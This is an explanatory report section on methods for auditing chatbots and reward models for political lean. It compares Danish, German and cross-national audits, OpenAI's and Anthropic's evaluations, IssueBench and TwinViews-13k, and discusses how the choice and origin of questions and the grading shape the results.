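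A Danish study also tested chatbots for a left lean, using statements from questionnaires for candidates in Denmark's 2022 and 2026 general elections. A team led by Stephanie Brandl gave the statements to several leading chatbots, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral, according to the University of Copenhagen news release *Researchers*. All of them came out at the centre or to the left of it, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party.

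The Danish results agree with the German audits, the Swiss questionnaire results and Ceron and colleagues' results on statements from seven European countries. The release gives no scores, so it is unclear how far left the Danish results are.

Brandl's team also created fictitious voters from the answers of real candidates and asked the chatbots to recommend a party for each. The chatbots disproportionately recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never made the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. A chatbot's own lean is thus a poor guide to the parties it will recommend, perhaps because it has better information about some parties than others.

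Researchers can use politicians' words to test chatbots in countries without such questionnaires. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected posts on X from about 200 politicians in 23 countries, with 100 posts each from the ruling and opposition sides. They translated the posts into English and used seven prompts to ask whether a model supported each post. They counted only stances that were reasonably consistent across the prompts.

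The main results cover nine models and five countries. In the United States, most models favoured posts by Democrats and opposed posts by Republicans, so the American lean also appears when politicians choose the subjects. But two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and a version of DeepSeek R1, also opposed partisan attacks. A party whose politicians posted more attacks would receive less support from these two, whatever its policies.

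The results from the other four countries, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Palestine, are little evidence of a left or right lean. GPT-5.6 Luna supported 42 of the 100 Russian opposition posts and only four from the ruling party, but opponents of Vladimir Putin's government differ widely in their economic and social views. In Ukraine and Palestine, all the models supported posts from both sides.

### Asia, Africa and Latin America

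Evidence from these regions is much thinner, especially evidence based on questions from local elections. Osman and colleagues' collection includes India, Indonesia, Pakistan, Mexico, Argentina, Brazil and El Salvador, but their main results cover none of them. Coverage depends on where politicians post publicly in large numbers. Osman and colleagues dropped Ethiopia, Nigeria and Tunisia because each had fewer than 100 suitable posts from at least one political side, which left Kenya and South Africa as the only African countries. China is missing because it blocks X.

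*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* has more on Asia and the Middle East. The nine models it tested all sided with Ukraine against Russia and with Greece in its dispute with Turkey over the Aegean islands. On five questions about China, only DeepSeek took the Chinese government's side every time. When a dispute involved countries with different languages, the models tended to favour the side whose language the researchers used. Many of the 24 issues concern territory, sovereignty or the rights of a particular group, so the answers can show that a model favours a country without showing whether it leans left or right.

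The same paper summarises earlier work by Motoki and colleagues, who found that ChatGPT's ordinary answers resembled those it gave when impersonating supporters of Lula, Brazil's left-wing president. That comparison uses ChatGPT's own portrayal of a Lula supporter as the reference point. If the model represents Brazilian politics inaccurately, the error affects both the reference point and the result.

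For countries without a voting advice application, an auditor could ask a language model to work out the parties' positions from their manifestos, but evidence from Germany suggests that the results would need careful checking. Dormuth and colleagues compared the parties' official Wahl-O-Mat answers with those from Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that draws on the parties' manifestos. The answers differed in 25% of cases and were direct opposites in about 6%, even though German parties publish detailed programmes and Wahl.Chat was built for this purpose.

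## Questions taken from surveys, written by researchers, drawn from users or generated by models

The German, Danish and Swiss audits used questionnaires that editors had written for voters. An auditor without such a questionnaire can take questions from an opinion survey, write new ones, collect them from chatbot users or have a language model generate them. Each of these sources favours some issues over others, and only surveys come with people's answers for comparison.

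### Survey questions

Pollsters often test a draft question on a small group before a full survey to check that people understand it as intended. They also repeat successful questions for years to track changes in opinion. An auditor who borrows such a question gets wording that has already worked with the public.

Surveys cover only the issues that pollsters chose to ask about. Interviews are short and the questions need to be on subjects most respondents have an opinion about, so pollsters concentrate on prominent national disputes. They also repeat old questions, which favours long-running issues over new ones. Technical subjects such as water rights or bank supervision seldom appear, although chatbot users may well ask about them.

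Chatbots also lean left on survey questions, including the Pew items, although some older models scored less far to the left on the World Values Survey than on a website quiz. Röttger, Hinck and colleagues argue in *IssueBench* that multiple-choice survey questions bear little resemblance to what people ask chatbots, the same objection OpenAI made to political quizzes.

### OpenAI's five slants

Writing new questions lets an auditor decide which issues to cover and how many questions to ask about each. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The company took topics such as energy independence and immigration from the platforms of the main American parties and added cultural subjects such as gender roles and parenting. OpenAI does not specify whether its staff or a language model wrote the questions.

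Parties tend to build their platforms around issues they want to campaign on, so a subject that both parties prefer to avoid is unlikely to appear. The cultural topics don't come from a comparable source and depend more on OpenAI's judgement of what matters.

Each topic has five questions: a neutral one, a mildly slanted one from each side and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the neutral question asks about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes the claim that the country is being invaded. This design should show how the user's slant affects the answer when the topic stays the same.

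However, the topic sometimes differs between the liberal and conservative questions. In a published example about family life, both liberal questions are about women's reproductive choices, while both conservative questions are about social pressure against having children. If a model gives worse answers to the liberal questions, the reason could be the questions' slant or the greater difficulty of writing fairly about abortion.

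A grading model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

An unrequested opinion in favour of gun control counts as much as one against it, so the score does not show whether a model leans left or right. The choice of topics can still change how biased the model appears.

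OpenAI reports worst-case bias scores of 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and scores about 30% lower for its GPT-5 models than for their predecessors. Even the reference answers it wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. The models showed little bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

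The average therefore depends on the share of charged questions. These make up 40% of OpenAI's set, although the company says the milder questions are closer to typical use. If a model scored 0.05 on mild questions and 0.20 on charged ones, its average would be 0.11 with OpenAI's mix and about 0.06 with only 5% charged questions.

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses in the sample presumably had nothing to do with politics. If 2% were political, up to 0.5% of those could be biased and the estimate would still hold. OpenAI acknowledges that the figure is low partly because users rarely ask politically slanted questions.

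The detailed evaluation covers only American English. OpenAI says early results show the same main kinds of bias in other regions, which it takes as a sign that its framework "generalizes globally". That may be true of the five faults, since one-sided coverage of a dispute, for example, can occur in any country. But the announcement gives no scores for other countries, and testing a model on topics from American party platforms provides little evidence of how it handles, for example, the German debate over military aid to Ukraine.

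OpenAI also chose the topics, defined bias, supplied the grading model and tested only its own products. It built the evaluation to train its models as well as to test them, so newer models may have improved more on these questions than on politics in general. Independent researchers could check this by grading answers to questions on topics OpenAI did not use.

### Anthropic's opposing pairs

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that presents each topic from both sides, using 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics and nine types of task. One prompt in a pair might request an argument for the Democrats' healthcare policies, and the other an argument for the Republicans'. Other tasks include writing stories, evaluating evidence and telling political jokes.

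*Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the documentation released with Anthropic's prompts, says the company started with 60 broad categories, such as police reform and abortion, and developed them into 150 topics prominent in American politics. It does not say who or what wrote the prompts, but Anthropic has published them, so others can judge the wording.

Every pair counts equally, so categories that Anthropic divided into more topics have more influence on the score. Anthropic acknowledges that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public.

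Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both answers in each pair and judged whether one was better or the two were similarly helpful. The even-handedness score is the percentage of pairs it judged similarly helpful. The results from November 2025 follow.

| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

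The comparison slightly favours Claude because both Claude models had Anthropic's usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes guidance on even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic found that such prompts can make a noticeable difference.

Newer Claude models have scored about the same or better. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports an improvement over Opus 4.8, mostly on prompts that ask the model to argue for a position, as in a persuasive essay. A test with more essays and fewer analytical questions would therefore have shown a larger improvement on the same topics. On Anthropic's website, Opus 5 acknowledged opposing views more often than its predecessor (75.8% against 59.5%).

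These high scores are consistent with the left lean found in other audits, because a model can help both sides equally well and still lean left when asked for its own view. The score also does not show which side a model favours when it treats the two unequally, as Llama 4 did in about a third of the pairs.

Pairing splits the prompts equally between the two sides, but the choice of topics still affects the scores. A model can easily write equally good essays for and against school vouchers, because both sides have well-known arguments. It may struggle to do so on a topic where the evidence strongly favours one side. A model is likely to score lower on a test that includes more such topics.

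To check the grading, Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5's judgements with GPT-5's and found that they matched on 92% of pairs. But most pairs were even-handed, so two graders would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was a moderate 0.55. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4. Anthropic found that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

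### Prompts from real users

Röttger and colleagues built IssueBench from messages that people had sent to chatbots. They filtered the messages in several steps, and each step affected which issues remained.

| Step | What remained |
|---|---|
| Collect the first message of each conversation in five datasets | 1.77 million prompts |
| Keep English prompts and remove obviously irrelevant ones, such as coding requests | 408,000 prompts |
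| Keep prompts that GPT-4 classifies as related to politics | 32,100 prompts |
| Group similar prompts into clusters of at least 15 | 19,700 prompts in 396 clusters |
| Remove unsuitable clusters and extract one issue from each of the others | 212 issues |
| Match the issues to questions that American voters have answered | 20 issues |

The five datasets do not represent all chatbot users. Some conversations come from a website for trying out models, and others from people who installed a browser plugin to share their chats. A research project on people's preferences supplied 0.5% of the original prompts but 9% of the political ones. Its participants may have discussed politics more than they would have on their own.

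The clustering favours popular subjects. About 12,500 political prompts, or 39%, did not fit any cluster, so an issue that only a few people raised was unlikely to be included. The researchers then removed 94 clusters of spam, 39 of very toxic prompts, 44 whose prompts shared a format rather than an issue, and six about predicting future events. This leaves 213 clusters, one more than the reported total. One of the toxic clusters contained anti-LGBTQ sentiments, so this step may have removed more material from one side of politics than from the other.

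The resulting list differs considerably from a pollster's. It includes 15 historical subjects, such as the Yugoslav Wars, and 14 on digital technology, such as the regulation of cryptocurrency. Another 25 concern crime or hateful ideologies. Röttger and colleagues say the list does not necessarily represent the politics of any particular country.

They also made 3,916 templates from users' requests for help with writing. Four annotators replaced the subject of each request with a blank and removed any slant, but kept the original spelling and style. For instance, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a "poeem" about whichever issue filled the blank. Combining all the templates with neutral, positive and negative versions of the 212 issues produces 2.49 million prompts. The researchers used 1,000 of the templates, or 636,000 prompts, to test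 ten models.

Llama 3.1 70B sorted each model's texts on each issue into six categories: entirely favourable, mostly favourable, neutral, mostly critical, entirely critical and refusal. The researchers called a model's stance on an issue consistent if at least half its texts fell into one category. On neutrally worded prompts, every model was consistent on at least 70% of the issues.

A model that is usually neutral on an issue also counts as consistent. GPT-4o mini was consistent on 180 issues, of which it was favourable on 67, critical on 44 and neutral on 69. Each of the ten models was consistently favourable or critical on between 43% and 52% of issues.

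Some of that one-sidedness is acceptable, since few people want a balanced essay on domestic violence. But even if GPT-4o mini was critical on all 25 issues about crime and hateful ideologies, it took a side on 86 of the other 187 (46%). It was strongly favourable towards gender-inclusive language and reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

### From 212 issues to 20

A favourable or critical stance does not by itself show a partisan lean, so Röttger and colleagues also needed to know how each party's voters felt about the same issues. They used results from iSideWith, a website where millions of volunteers answer political questions, but only 20 of the 212 issues directly matched a question on the site.

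For each issue, they subtracted the share of critical texts from the share of favourable ones. They scored voters the same way from their yes and no answers, so both scores run from −1 to +1. They then compared voters with the largest model from each of six families. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues. Their average distance was 0.27 from Democrats and 0.77 from Republicans.

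Results can differ widely between issues. On legalising same-sex marriage, for example, the models scored between +0.91 and +0.95, while Republican voters scored −0.24. On the death penalty, the models scored about −0.5, while Democrats were almost evenly divided at −0.04. This shows that models can be closer to Democrats than to Republicans on an issue and still be well to the left of Democrats.

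The partisan result covers only 20 of the 212 issues, so it is much narrower than the headline number suggests. The other 192 provide no evidence about which party the models resemble. The models would be closer to Democrats on only 8% of the full list if they were closer to Republicans on all 192, and on 99% if they were closer to Democrats on all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, and it hardly makes sense to ask which party the models resemble on subjects such as the French Revolution.

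The 20 issues were chosen from the 212 because an American political website also asked about them, and the researchers describe them as polarising between the parties. As with the most partisan Pew questions, this makes a lean easier to detect. If the 20 had been a random sample, the result of 17 out of 20 would have a 95% interval of roughly 64% to 95%, which would be enough to show that the models usually sided with Democrats across all 212.

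Matching the issues to iSideWith's questions also removes much of the advantage of starting with real users. Users decided which issues reached the list of 212, but only those that iSideWith asks about counted towards the partisan result. The issues behind that result may therefore resemble those in an ordinary political quiz more than those in chatbot conversations.

Another weakness of the scale is that voters had to answer yes or no, while models could write neutral texts. A model that always wrote neutrally would score zero on every issue and appear closer to whichever party was more divided. This cannot explain the result for same-sex marriage, where the models were far from neutral, but it could affect the results for issues on which they were more balanced.

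Röttger and colleagues limit the result to the 20 issues, which they say may not represent American politics as a whole, and note that iSideWith's users may not represent American voters. They also say that the result does not explain why the models lean towards Democrats.

The wider list is more useful for comparing models, since it does not depend on voter data. The ten models took very similar stances overall, so most selections from the 212 issues would show little difference between them. Questions about China were the main exception. Qwen and DeepSeek usually wrote favourably about China's political system and often neutrally about its internet restrictions, while the other models were more critical. An audit with many questions about China would make the Chinese and American models look much less alike than the full IssueBench does.

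### Statements generated by a model

A language model can quickly produce thousands of political statements and label each one as left or right. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to generate pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements because they could find few large sets matched by topic. They repeatedly asked it for 50 pairs, each with a topic label, until they had 13,855, and called the collection TwinViews-13k.

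The prompt did not list any topics, so GPT-3.5 chose the issues, set the number of pairs for each, wrote both sides and supplied the answer key. For a survey or a voting advice application, several people would normally divide these tasks.

Two of the researchers read random samples and found no statements that were apolitical or on the wrong side. They also had a small model, Gemma 2B, classify every statement. On average, it gave the left-wing statements an 81% probability of being liberal and the right-wing ones a 65% probability of being conservative. The researchers describe one right-wing statement, which supported parents' freedom to choose early education that fits their values, as a conservative view in a style more typical of the left.

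A version of GPT-3.5 checked 300 of the pairs and nearly always agreed with the labels. This is weak confirmation, because a closely related model wrote the statements and probably separates left from right in much the same way.

Fulay and colleagues used TwinViews to test reward models, which score texts so that developers can train chatbots to produce higher-scoring answers. Three publicly available reward models all gave left-wing statements higher scores on average. The researchers then trained 12 of their own on true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. Eleven of these also gave left-wing statements higher scores.

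The results varied considerably by topic. Each figure in the next table is the sum of the topic's estimated effect and the general left–right effect in the researchers' regression. Negative numbers mean higher scores for left-wing statements, and positive numbers mean higher scores for right-wing ones. The two columns use different scales.

| Topic | Publicly available reward models | Reward models trained on facts |
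|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Healthcare | −0.54 | +0.02 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Fulay and colleagues conclude that both groups of models preferred right-wing statements on taxes. For the publicly available models, this preference is small compared with the standard errors of the two estimates behind it, 0.14 and 0.18, so it may not differ from zero. Their left lean on climate change is much larger. In a test with only these two topics, about 92% of the statements would have to be about taxes to cancel it out.

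The overall lean in TwinViews therefore depends partly on how many pairs GPT-3.5 wrote about each topic. These results also describe reward models, not chatbots. A reward model influences a chatbot's training, but the chatbot's answers also depend on many other things, such as its original training data and the user's prompt.

### How a generator's idea of politics affects a test

A model that writes the statements for a test can tilt the result even if it labels every statement correctly. In one TwinViews pair, the left-wing statement is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights and protections as other citizens. The right-wing statement is that marriage should be limited to a man and a woman and that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values. Many moderate conservatives would accept the first and object to at least part of the second, so a chatbot with their views would score on the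 left.

Other pairs are better matched. On business regulation, one statement supports more rules to protect consumers and the environment, and the other supports fewer rules to promote innovation and growth. Each gives a reason its supporters would recognise, and neither is extreme.

A model that generates survey statements might consistently write mild left-wing ones and harsh right-wing ones if the descriptions of conservatives in its training data come mainly from their opponents. Generating more statements would not fix this, because the same model would write them.

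Style can also reveal where a statement comes from. Fulay and colleagues trained a simple program on each of their four collections of facts. The program looked only at words and short phrases, and it showed a political lean similar to that of the reward models only for the collection that language models had written. The facts were not meant to be political, so the language models had probably left patterns in the wording that happened to match left-wing or right-wing language. The researchers warn that both the prompts and the models used to generate data can introduce bias.

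An auditor could reduce these risks by giving the generator a list of issues from another source, using several models to write the statements, and asking supporters of each party whether the statements express views they hold. The last check is the most valuable, because an auditor cannot use the generator or a related model to establish whether the generator portrays conservatives accurately. However, surveying supporters would add back much of the cost that generated questions are meant to avoid.

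Language models usually influence even the question sets drawn from real users. In IssueBench, GPT-4 classified prompts as political or not and GPT-4o suggested descriptions for the clusters of prompts, although people chose the final issues.

### Why the effect of origin is still unclear

None of these studies isolates the effect of a question's origin, because the sets differ in several other respects.

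| Origin | Issues | What the tested model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey (Pew) | Subjects chosen by pollsters | Picks an option | Closeness to each party's supporters |
| Developer, five slants | 100 mainly American topics | Answers a question | Amount of bias, without direction |
| Developer, opposing pairs | 150 American topics | Helps each side with a task | Share of pairs treated alike |
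| Users | 212 issues | Writes a text | Support for or opposition to an issue |
| Generated | Topics chosen by GPT-3.5 | Scores statements | Preference for left or right |

If a chatbot leans further left on model-generated statements than on survey questions, the cause could be the issues, the format or the scoring. Faulborn and colleagues compared quiz and survey statements using the same format and scoring, but the two sets covered different issues, and people, not models, had written both.

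A controlled study would cover the same issues in the same proportions with questions from surveys, researchers, users and models, so that the mix of issues could not cause a difference between the scores. It could take one question per issue from each source and turn them all into statements with the same answer options. It would also need people from both parties to answer every statement. Otherwise, researchers could not tell whether generated statements produce a different score because a model wrote them or because they are more extreme.

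Such a study would need many issues, because with only 20 it could reliably detect only a large effect. If the difference between two statements on the same issue has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average difference is about 0.11 with 20 issues and 0.05 with 100. Turning users' prompts into statements would also make them less realistic, because it would remove the requests for a poem or a speech.
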